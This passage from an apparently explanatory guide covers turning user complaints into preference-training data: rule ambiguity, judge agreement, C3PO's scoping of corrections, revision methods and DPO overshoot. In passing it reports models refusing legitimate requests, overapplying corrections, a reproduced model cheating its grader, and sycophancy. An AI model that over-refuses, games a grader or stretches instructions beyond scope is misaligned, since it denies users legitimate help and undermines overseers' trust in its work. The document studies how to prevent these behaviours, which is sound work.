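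- **Reinforcement learning.** The researchers trained the smaller model with a reward that was 80% for agreement among the interpreters and 20% for staying close to the original text.

The results look spectacular. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and its entropy on the 5,000 conversations fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The best rewrites of the other four rules also ended below 0.1. (These figures aren't comparable with the ones in the table, which came from five different models.)

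But three of the five rewrites turned a duty into a ban. A response originally had to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and afterward it only had to avoid promoting or condoning them. This may explain much of the improvement, because interpreters can disagree about whether a soup recipe opposes torture, but it plainly doesn't promote it. The change matters when a response does concern torture, since an indifferent description might break the old rule and satisfy the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions didn't think the meaning had changed substantially. A developer could get the same easy agreement by reducing the business-plan complaint to a ban on the word "great", but the rule would no longer require a response to mention the lease.

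The reward for staying close to the original offers only limited protection against changes in meaning, because it counts changed characters. Adding "not" to a rule reverses its meaning but changes only four characters. The prompting method, which had no such reward, turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a rule that every response must include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the human reviewers judged that the rule's meaning had changed, giving this version an average of −0.86 on a scale from −1 (meaning changed) to 1 (meaning preserved).

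These tests all present one rule at a time, but a developer may paste the complaint into a long spec. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) examines whether a judge applies a rule the same way when the rule is alone and when it is part of a larger set. The developer should make the same comparison, using the prompt that the generator and judge will receive.

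### Looking for trouble in a whole spec

Ordinary conversations seldom bring two rules into conflict, so a random sample can miss serious problems. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write user requests that pitted the two values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

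This produced more than 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each one, and another model rated how strongly every response favored or opposed each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. In over 70,000 scenarios, the responses diverged substantially across most of the models.

Different companies want different behavior, so this alone doesn't prove that any spec is faulty. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at five OpenAI models and had three judges check their responses against OpenAI's published Model Spec. If five very different responses all fail, there may be no response that would pass. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, about five times as often. When the researchers sorted scenarios by the amount of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7%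 at the high end, a thirteenfold difference. ("Failed" here includes responses that the judges found ambiguous.)

The correlation isn't conclusive, because hard requests might cause models both to disagree and to make mistakes even under a perfect spec. But the researchers also read examples and found real conflicts between the spec's principles. One principle is to assume that users have good intentions, and another restricts dangerous information. When a request could serve either research or harm, helping violates the second principle and refusing violates the first.

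The three judges often disagreed as well. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 72% of responses, on average. That sounds respectable, but judges can agree by luck. On average, they flagged 40% of responses as problematic. Two judges who flagged 40% at random would both flag a response 16% of the time and both pass it 36% of the time, so they would agree on 52%. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far a panel gets from chance agreement, $P_e$, toward perfect agreement:

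$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually describe 0.42 as moderate.

Zhang and colleagues found that most of these disagreements came from different interpretations rather than carelessness. In one case, a user asked for a bank's loan-approval algorithm, and the response gave a simplified teaching example. One judge accepted it as educational, while another rejected it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. The spec's writers could settle this by adding one sentence about when a disclaimer is necessary.

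Comparing verdicts can still miss a gap if every response passes. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all five OpenAI models refused. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges found all five responses equally compliant. For the business-plan complaint, a developer could have several generators write the corrected reply and compare the results. If every judge approves both a gentle reply and a brutal one, the developer needs to specify the tone in the complaint.

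### Translating a requirement into logic

A panel can reveal disagreement only in cases someone has thought to include. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, avoid this limitation by translating requirements into formal logic. They used 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine. A Claude model translated each requirement five times, at a setting that made its output more variable. A program called a solver then compared the translations. It can prove that two formulas always agree or produce a specific situation in which they don't.

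One requirement set an air-detection limit for a flow of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next set a different limit for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. Of the 64 requirements, 12 produced translations that didn't match. The researchers gave the conflicting situations to the model, which reworded the requirements until none of the 64 had translations that disagreed.

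The other 52 requirements may still have been ambiguous. All five translations came from the same model, which may have made the same guess each time, as the coding models sometimes did with incomplete descriptions. Flattery is also harder to define in formal logic than flow rates are. But a developer could still look for a situation that separates two readings. Given two interpretations of the complaint, a language model could write a plan and a reply that is acceptable under one but not the other. Asking the adviser to judge that example would be much better than asking what they mean by "great".

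### Agreement is not fidelity

One of Hall and Eiers' twelve clarified requirements concerned a pump that adds a drug to stop the patient's blood from clotting. The clarification changed how the pump delivers the drug from "at the set rate or set volume" to "at exactly the set rate". All five translations now matched, but the option of a set volume had disappeared. The system passes its final wording to a person, who might notice the change. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they don't directly measure whether a translation is faithful to the original intent.

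Checking the requirements for contradictions wouldn't have caught this. In another experiment, Hall and Eiers put faults into the 64 requirements one at a time. One fault reversed an instruction to disconnect the patient's filter and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid was too cold. None of the 64 altered sets contained a contradiction. The system detected 63 of the faults, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the correct one. A developer who has misread a complaint has no correct version to compare their reading with.

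Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

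Using models from different companies isn't a reliable solution. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another kind of automated judge make mistakes in the same places. Its possible explanations include overly literal reading and unwritten conventions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge may also overlook an error in a response because it would have made the same one.

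These studies measured mistakes on questions with known answers, so applying their results to interpretations of a complaint is an inference. For example, five judges who don't know an adviser's standard might all accept praise for a plan that makes a small profit. The entropy would be zero, even though the adviser knows that no bank would lend against the plan.

More detailed instructions can make this harder to spot. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), panels of models decided which rules an automated checker could verify. When the researchers added a decision procedure and worked examples to the instructions, the share of disputed rules fell by 31 percentage points for the EU's AI Act and by 20 for rules from FINRA, which regulates American brokers. The added detail improved accuracy on some disputed rules, but the paper concludes that overall it moved the models "toward each other and away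 from the answer".

Readers with different backgrounds should be less likely to share a blind spot. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) simulates a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert by drawing on progressively larger collections of Wikipedia articles. The method missed some ambiguities because all three readers gave answers that were vague in the same way. For example, one requirement was to detect "data submission errors", and none of the readers specified which errors those were. Nair and Anish insist that a human analyst check every proposed rewrite.

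To discover a shared misreading, the developer needs verdicts from someone who knows the intent, here the adviser. The adviser needs to see cases on which the judges agreed as well as those that divided them, even though this takes more time, because judges who share a misreading can give the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues found a scenario in which all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that the refusals broke the spec's principles about presenting any side of a debate, a violation that a search for disagreement among the models would have missed.

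So the adviser should also judge some cases on which the panel was unanimous, without seeing the panel's verdict. If the panel is wrong about 5% of these, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 45 has a 90% chance. A misunderstanding of something as basic as the bank's standard would affect many more cases. If it affected 30%, a sample of ten would almost certainly include at least one.

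Each rewrite needs a separate check, because random cases may not test the words that changed. The developer can look for a reply that the old wording allowed and the new wording forbids, or the reverse, and ask the adviser whether that change was intended. For the anticlotting pump, the developer would ask whether it may still deliver a set volume.

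## Deciding where the correction applies

A correction can spread too far even when everyone agrees on what the description means. Stephan and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." If the model also stops using emojis in messages to the user's friends, it has applied the correction where it doesn't belong, which the researchers call *overgeneralization*. Similarly, a chatbot trained on the business-plan complaint might start finding fault with sound plans, or criticize a six-year-old's pretend cloud shop as if it were a real business.

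Preference pairs can't prevent this by themselves. Suppose all ten thousand pairs concern flawed plans and the frank response wins every time. A model that is frank only about flawed plans would rank every pair correctly, and so would a model that is harsh about everything. Both could have the same loss, so the data doesn't favor the first. The reference model in the DPO loss limits drift, but the loss compares the two models only on the prompts in the pairs, so it doesn't measure changes in replies about cloud shops.

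The developer therefore also needs examples of where the model should stay the same.

### How C3PO produces the examples

In 2024 Stephan and colleagues presented a way to get those examples from a single sentence of feedback. They called it C3PO, for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization. In one of their cases, the feedback asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. The procedure has five steps:

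1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts that are slightly broader than the feedback's topic, such as "data structures in various languages". The extra breadth leaves room in each category for questions that the feedback doesn't cover.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes *in-scope prompts*, where the correction should apply. One is "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
3. GPT-4 also writes *near-scope prompts*, which only look as if the correction should apply. "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" mentions Python but doesn't ask for code. GPT-4 then reviews its list and rewrites any prompt that falls within the topic after all.
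4. The researchers add *out-of-scope prompts*, which they draw at random from an existing collection. These have nothing to do with the feedback, like "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"
5. The original model answers all the prompts. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback, and each revision becomes the chosen response in a pair with the original answer. The near-scope and out-of-scope answers stay as they are, as demonstrations of behavior to preserve.

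Each piece of feedback gets 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope examples.

### The combined loss

C3PO trains on all three sets at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{near}})$$

The DPO term teaches the correction from the in-scope pairs. The other two terms are the ordinary supervised loss on the model's own earlier answers, so they grow if the model becomes less likely to give those answers. A model that is harsh about everything would still have a low DPO loss, but its harshness would raise the other two terms. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much those two terms count.

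Stephan and colleagues searched for good values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ using ten pieces of feedback, and found that both had to be above zero. The exact value of $\lambda_1$ didn't matter much, and they chose 0.2. But raising $\lambda_2$ above 0.1 made the model much worse at following the feedback and barely reduced overgeneralization any further. This is probably because near-scope prompts resemble in-scope ones, so keeping the model's behavior the same on near-scope prompts also limits how much it changes on in-scope ones.

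### What the 2024 test found

The researchers tested C3PO on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for only some contexts. They wrote half of the feedback themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest.

The researchers compared each new response with the original model's response to the same prompt. On in-scope prompts, they measured adherence with a score from −1 to 1 for how much better the new response followed the feedback. Simple rules produced the score for 14 pieces of feedback, such as requests to use a certain word, and GPT-4 scored the others. On near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, they ignored the sign of the score, so a shift in either direction counted as unwanted change. A perfect method would have an adherence of 1 and an unwanted change of 0. The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus unwanted change.

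| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change elsewhere | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Supervised training on revised responses | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Supervised training, plus examples to preserve | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
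| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Prompting achieved the best adherence, but the model often applied the feedback where it was irrelevant, even though the prompt told it not to. Having the model reason about relevance first halved this problem but greatly reduced adherence. DPO alone had the worst adherence and applied the feedback most often where it was irrelevant. The supervised loss terms therefore apparently helped the model learn the correction as well as limit where it applied it.

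Compared with prompting, C3PO reduced adherence by about a sixth and unwanted change by 70%. It needs nearly two thousand extra examples and a training run for each piece of feedback. The researchers found one way to reduce this work when there are several corrections. They trained on two pieces of feedback separately and added the two sets of weight changes. In ten such trials, the combined model did about as well on each piece as the model trained on that piece alone.

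These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts, and real users ask about a wider range of things than a generator tends to produce.

### Newer models still overgeneralize

Mistral-7B is a weak model by today's standards, so newer models might not have this problem. Most of the recent evidence comes from chatbots that store a user's preferences in memory and read them before each conversation. Their weights don't change, so applying these results to training is an inference, but in both settings the model has to determine whether an instruction fits the case.

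*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models stored preferences, such as a humorous tone or a nickname, and asked them to write to formal recipients like tax agents and loan officers. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the preferences it should have left out, and GPT-5.2 applied 41%. One model began a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" A later version of Mistral-7B had the lowest rate, 38%, but only because it tended to ignore preferences in general. It applied 50% of the appropriate ones, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was therefore much more selective than Mistral, while Gemini 3 Pro applied nearly all preferences whether or not they were appropriate.

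When Yoon and colleagues explicitly told the models to use only the preferences that suited the task, Gemini's rate of misuse fell from 86% to 13% and GPT-5.2's fell to 22%. Neither lost more than four percentage points on the appropriate preferences. This is a much better tradeoff than Mistral-7B's in 2024, though the tests differ too much for a close comparison.

Prompts that only look relevant are especially hard. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls them "baiting" questions and scores models on answering them without needless references to the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95 out of 100 with no memory and between 22 and 40 with four different memory systems. With each system, it scored lower on baiting questions than on completely unrelated ones. If training behaves similarly, a developer who preserves behavior only on unrelated prompts will miss the worst of the overgeneralization.

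An experiment in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the adviser's complaint. Users told a model that uncritical feedback had hurt them, for example because someone had approved a report without checking it. The model could then write itself a note. In new sessions, the researchers asked it to evaluate 40 sound arguments. Without a note, the five Claude models they tested alleged flaws in at most 4% of the arguments. With notes, four of the five did so in 46% to 65% of cases, including 54% for Claude Fable 5, the strongest of them. Notes also reduced how often Claude Opus 4.7 preferred the user's poem when it was the better of two, from 55% to 24%.

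Liang and colleagues found that a model can spread an instruction too far in two ways. It can write a note that is broader than what the user asked for, or it can apply a properly limited note too broadly. In another of their experiments, users told the model during minor coding chores that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation, and a judge rated 93% of the 599 resulting notes as broader than the user's instruction. In a training pipeline, the developer's reading of a complaint corresponds to the note. A reading such as "Be more critical of people's ideas" would be too broad even before the generator wrote any prompts.

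### Knowing the scope and ignoring it

Models can often identify which instructions don't apply, but may still follow them when writing. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) first asked models only to label which stored preferences fitted a situation. On the *BenchPreS* cases, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the inappropriate preferences. When it had to write the message, it used them anyway, and a judge rated how strongly they showed at 9.4 out of 10 on average.

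Jang and colleagues traced most of the problem to the decision about whether to apply a preference. Mentioning in the prompt that the model would also have to write an answer made it more likely to choose the label "apply". It still distinguished appropriate preferences from inappropriate ones about as well as before, but was more inclined to apply both. Giving another model more room to reason made almost no difference.

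A developer can use this when building training data by first asking a generator, in a separate request, whether the correction applies to each prompt, instead of asking it to write a correction "where appropriate". The developer then sends only the prompts labeled "yes" to the model that writes the corrected responses. Nobody in these studies tried this on training data, but it takes little extra work.

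### Corrections that overshoot in training

Direct evidence from training also supports this. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by abandoning a correct answer because a user objects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to teach four small models to stand firm when a user objected without giving evidence. It then tested whether the models would still correct a wrong answer when given good evidence.

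For three of the models, the training reduced unjustified yielding on all four sets of questions. But in nine of those twelve cases, by at least one measure, the model also became less willing to accept evidence. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 33 percentage points less often on fact-checking questions, but its justified corrections also fell by about 50 points.

Ma and colleagues also added pairs in which the model should change its answer. These served much the same purpose as near-scope examples, since the user still disagrees but has a good reason. This helped, but the two abilities didn't improve together in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and question set. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests a reason. Models that readily adopt a user's position also tend to adopt one from a reliable source, so a correction that weakens the first habit can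 weaken the second.

A model can resist sycophancy and still accept correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a similar check, in which a simulated user tentatively offered the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly. Models trained with the paper's method accepted the right answer 65% to 80% of the time and also resisted sycophancy well.

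Excessive refusal is the same kind of error. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help burglars, and every training prompt about picking a lock ends in a refusal, the model may also turn away someone locked out of their own house. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, deals with this by removing some of the examples in which the right response is to decline. That makes refusals rarer in the data but doesn't show the model which requests to accept. A near-scope example in which the locked-out homeowner gets a helpful answer would show the model one such request.

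### Replaying the old answers

C3PO's central idea, training on the original model's answers wherever nothing should change, has held up well. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026) tested it on a problem OpenAI had reported that April. OpenAI had rewarded metaphors about creatures when its chatbot was playing a nerdy character. The habit spread to other characters, and the chatbot began mentioning goblins in conversations where they were irrelevant.

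The researchers recreated this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to mention goblins when its instructions began with "You are a helpful assistant". Under other instructions, it then mentioned goblins in 39% of its responses. When they mixed answers from the original model into the training data, that figure fell to 4%, while the rate under the training instruction rose slightly, from 56% to 63%. The added answers all came from conversations with no special instructions, yet they still reduced goblin mentions under the other instructions, which they didn't cover.

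This kind of boundary is easy to learn because a fixed sentence at the start of the conversation marks it. Results are mixed on how strictly to hold the model to its old behavior. When Stephan and colleagues tried matching the original model's full set of probabilities for each next token, the model followed the feedback much less well. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar, and it worked about as well as replay.

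Restraining training as a whole is less useful. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that when training updates the whole model, changing the settings or adding regularization (penalties that restrain learning) generally can't limit the spread of a behavior without also limiting the behavior itself. Updating only the last three layers sometimes limited the spread without this side effect. Zhao and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained a model on programming tasks with a grader that it could cheat. A penalty for drifting from the original model stopped the cheating but also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy. When they applied the penalty only to responses under the default instructions, the cheating almost disappeared and the improvement remained.

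### Drawing the line for the business-plan complaint

Here are some prompts that a developer might use for the complaint about business plans:

| Scope | Prompt | What the chatbot should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In | "My dog-grooming van will cost $190 a day. I'll wash six dogs and clear $10 on each. What do you think?" | Point out that the van needs nineteen dogs a day |
| In | "I'll buy phone chargers for $8, sell them for $9 and pay $3 to ship each one. Rate my plan out of ten." | Point out the $2 loss on every sale |
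| In | "I'm remortgaging my house to rent out skis in a town with four days of snow a year. Excited?" | Point out the lack of snow |
| Near | "I've cleaned offices for eleven years, and four clients have signed contracts worth twice my costs. Is going out on my own a good plan?" | Praise the plan, as before |
| Near | "I'm six and my shop sells clouds. A cloud costs one cookie. Do you like my shop?" | Play along, as before |
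| Near | "What should a business plan for a bakery include?" | Answer as before |
| Out | "How long should I boil an egg?" | Answer as before |
| Out | "Translate 'the train is late' into Portuguese." | Answer as before |

C3PO would easily produce a prompt like the bakery question, but it would have more trouble producing one like the office cleaner's. This is because its instructions give GPT-4 a topic and ask for near-scope prompts outside that topic. That works for feedback such as "be more concise when emailing my boss", where the recipient marks the boundary. But the cleaner's plan and the van plan share a topic and differ only in quality. A generator given the topic "feedback on business plans" would probably put both in scope. The model would then revise its deserved praise for the cleaner's plan into criticism, and training would reward the criticism.

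To avoid this, the developer can give the generator a condition instead of a topic: "If the plan has a flaw that would sink it, name the flaw. Otherwise, respond as before." Even small models can follow rules of this form in simple settings. In *Test, then Route* (2026), Gemma 3 4B applied an if-then-else rule correctly about 96% of the time when choosing between fixed answers, though the paper didn't test free-form writing. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which stores corrections for AI agents along with the conditions for using them, reports evidence that explicit conditions keep agents from applying a correction to the wrong request.

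The condition still leaves hard cases. C3PO's instructions avoid these by requiring near-scope prompts to be "so clearly outside the topic" that nobody would need to edit the responses, and in-scope prompts to be just as clearly inside. This keeps mislabeled examples out of the data but also excludes every case that could show where the boundary lies. Yoon and colleagues likewise dropped cases on which people might disagree, so the failures they found were on easy cases.

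Suppose a fifteen-year-old shares a plan for a lemonade stand that will lose $12 over the summer. The adviser might want the chatbot to point out the loss, because learning to check the numbers is a large part of the value of running a stand. A parent might want it to say that the stand sounds fun. The right response depends on what the adviser wants the correction to do, so more data and better training can't settle it. *TellOnce* (2026) presents a system that turns users' corrections of coding agents into lasting rules. The system depends on working out when each correction should apply, which the paper acknowledges can be hard to do reliably.

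If no person decides whether the correction applies to the lemonade stand, the generator puts that prompt in one set or the other, or leaves it out. If it is left out, the chatbot's reply depends on how the training generalizes. The developer could instead show the adviser a dozen such prompts and ask whether the chatbot should answer each one differently from how it does now. If the answer for the lemonade stand is yes, someone still has to work out what the chatbot should tell a fifteen-year-old about losing $12.

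## Writing the unwanted response and its replacement

Once a developer knows that the chatbot should answer a prompt differently, the preference pair needs a chosen reply and a rejected one. A model can revise a faulty reply, write two replies under opposed instructions, or write several replies for a judge to rank. Training can pick up any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected replies, and those differences depend on the method used.

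### Revising a faulty reply

The most direct method is to take a reply that has the fault and change only that. If the chatbot calls the dog-grooming van a fantastic plan, a model can rewrite the reply to mention the nineteen dogs and leave the advice about shampoo alone. The original becomes the rejected response and the revision becomes the chosen one.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) named this method direct principle feedback in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. They wanted a chatbot to avoid a topic when instructed to. This is hard because mentioning a topic in the instructions makes a model more likely to bring it up, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant will think of one. The researchers had GPT-4 list about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas, and made one of each pair the forbidden topic. Another model planned and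 wrote conversations in which the chatbot ended up mentioning the forbidden topic, then critiqued and rewrote the chatbot's last reply. The final dataset had 162,000 conversations.

When the reviser could see the plan for the conversation, it tended to leave the forbidden topic in, so the researchers hid the plan. They also discarded pairs in which the original never mentioned the topic or the revision still did. The van complaint would need the same check, although a program can find "Adidas" much more easily than flattery.

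Before training, an open model with 13 billion weights mentioned the forbidden topic in 34% of test replies, whether or not its instructions prohibited it. After training, it did so in 15% of replies with the prohibition and still 34% without it. GPT-4's rate with the prohibition was 13%. So the smaller model had learned to obey the instruction, not just to avoid certain brands.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had a stronger model revise the responses. Their method, CLAIR, asks for a minimal revision so that the original and revised responses have fewer irrelevant differences. They compared it with ranking by a judge, using the same 32,000 prompts to train Llama 3 8B. GPT-4-turbo both revised and judged the model's own answers. The table shows the gain in percentage points on two versions of a general test, at the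 best of 18 checkpoints. APO-zero is their alternative to the DPO loss.

| How the pairs were made | DPO, June test | APO-zero, June test | DPO, August test | APO-zero, August test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge ranks other models' answers | 1.10 | 0.80 | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| Judge ranks the model's own answers | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
| Stronger model revises the model's answer | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |

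The paper's headline result, 7.65, required both the revisions and the new loss, APO-zero. Revisions did worse than ranking the model's own answers on both versions of the test when training used ordinary DPO. They did better with APO-zero, though by only 0.6 points on the August version. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch, the model got worse under both losses, so keeping most of the original text seems to help.

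The revisions weren't always minimal either. In one example, the original answer miscounted the Parisian restaurants in a table. The revision fixed the count but also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The researchers had asked for better clarity, correctness and engagement, and the revision provided all three. A developer who only wants the revision to mention the lease should request just that change.

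### Replying under opposed instructions

A model can also write both replies from scratch when instructed to show the fault in one and avoid it in the other. In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2025) gave a model a scoring rubric and asked for responses that would score high, moderate or low. One rubric rewarded fragmented, illogical writing, so a high-scoring movie review was absurd and a low-scoring one was conventional.

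Each pair of reviews went into the training data twice. The absurd review was the chosen response when the instruction was to be absurd, and the rejected response when the instruction was to be conventional. Since each review is chosen once and rejected once, a model can't reduce the loss by always favoring the longer one and has to use the instruction.

This took only 900 examples. Afterward, Mistral-Nemo-12B hit the requested scoring band 83% of the time, up from 60%, and four other open models improved by 9 to 26 points. The test used the same rubrics as the training, so it doesn't show that the models would follow a new one. The method suits a style that users can switch on and off better than it suits the van complaint, because the adviser wants a frank chatbot without having to ask each time. The developer would therefore drop the instructions and keep only one version of each pair,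 which removes the protection against favoring length.

Some projects derive the two instructions from a description of a character trait. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) defines the high and low ends of five personality traits and has Gemini 3 Pro write examples of each. Persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait, also start from a description of the trait.

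The trait "flatters the user" is easy to describe, but its opposite could be harshness, so the second instruction should describe the behavior the adviser wants.

It may also help if the chatbot being trained writes the replacement itself. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes making pairs to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. The developers tried refusals written by people and refusals the model wrote when instructed to refuse, and adopted the model's own. One likely advantage is that both responses in the pair then have the same style.

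### Letting a judge rank several replies

In the third method, the chatbot answers the same prompt several times and a judge scores the answers. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) describes a typical recent design, for a model that helps people reframe how they explain events. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. The researchers discard the pair if the scores differ by less than half a point or the texts are nearly identical.

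Both replies are then in the chatbot's own voice, but they can differ in anything that affected the judge's score. The judge can also choose only from what the chatbot writes. If the chatbot never mentions the lease in eight attempts, the best of the eight may be slightly milder flattery. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that preference data provides no signal about a response that never appears in it. Ranking therefore works best for a fault the chatbot shows only some of the time. If it praises nearly every plan, revision is a better choice.

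### How a correction overshoots

In the paper that introduced C3PO, Stephan and colleagues proved that the target of DPO training can be calculated when one source always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. The first source is called the good policy $\pi^+$ and the second the bad policy $\pi^-$, where a policy is a model together with any instructions it has.

Imagine a pair of responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with the labels removed. Either the good policy wrote $y_1$ and the bad policy wrote $y_2$, or it was the other way around. If both were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one:

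$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi^+(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi^-(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi^+(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi^-(y_2 \mid x) + \pi^+(y_2 \mid x)\,\pi^-(y_1 \mid x)}$$

Dividing this by the probability that $y_2$ is the chosen one gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi^+(y_1 \mid x)\,/\,\pi^-(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^+(y_2 \mid x)\,/\,\pi^-(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same odds are $e^{\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}$. Taking logarithms shows that the two expressions match if the reward is

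$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}$$

plus any amount that is the same for every response to the prompt. So the reward depends on how much more often the good policy writes a response than the bad policy does. A response that both write equally often gets a reward of zero, however good it is.

The next step is to put this reward into the earlier formula for the best trade between reward and drift. The bad policy is usually the original chatbot, so it also serves as the reference model:

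$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^-(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 1$, the bad policy cancels out and the trained model copies the good policy exactly. If $\beta$ is smaller, the trained model goes further than the good policy in the same direction.

Suppose there are only three possible replies to the van plan: a blunt rejection, a balanced reply that names the flaw and encourages the user to rework the numbers, and pure praise. The good policy writes them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the bad policy with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio is squared, and the weights before rescaling are

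$$0.1 \times 7^2 = 4.9, \qquad 0.2 \times 1^2 = 0.2, \qquad 0.7 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^2 \approx 0.014$$

They add up to about 5.11, so the blunt rejection gets 4.9/5.11, or about 96%. The same calculation works for other values of $\beta$:

| | Blunt rejection | Balanced reply | Pure praise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad policy | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Good policy | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Trained model, $\beta = 2$ | 36.3% | 27.4% | 36.3% |
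| Trained model, $\beta = 1$ | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Trained model, $\beta = 0.5$ | 95.8% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Trained model, $\beta = 0.1$ | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

The good policy was blunt 70% of the time, but the model trained on its replies is blunt 96% of the time. The balanced reply has almost disappeared, even though both policies wrote it equally often. An adviser who approved the mix after reading a sample of the chosen responses would get a much blunter chatbot than the sample suggested.

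Real training won't follow the formula exactly. The proof assumes the two policies generate their responses independently, but a revision depends on the reply it revises. The formula also describes the result of perfect training with unlimited data. Stephan and colleagues confirmed it in a simulation with 100 possible actions and 100 million pairs, but C3PO trains on far fewer pairs. They used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for real feedback, but the models followed the feedback imperfectly, and raising $\beta$ made them follow it less.

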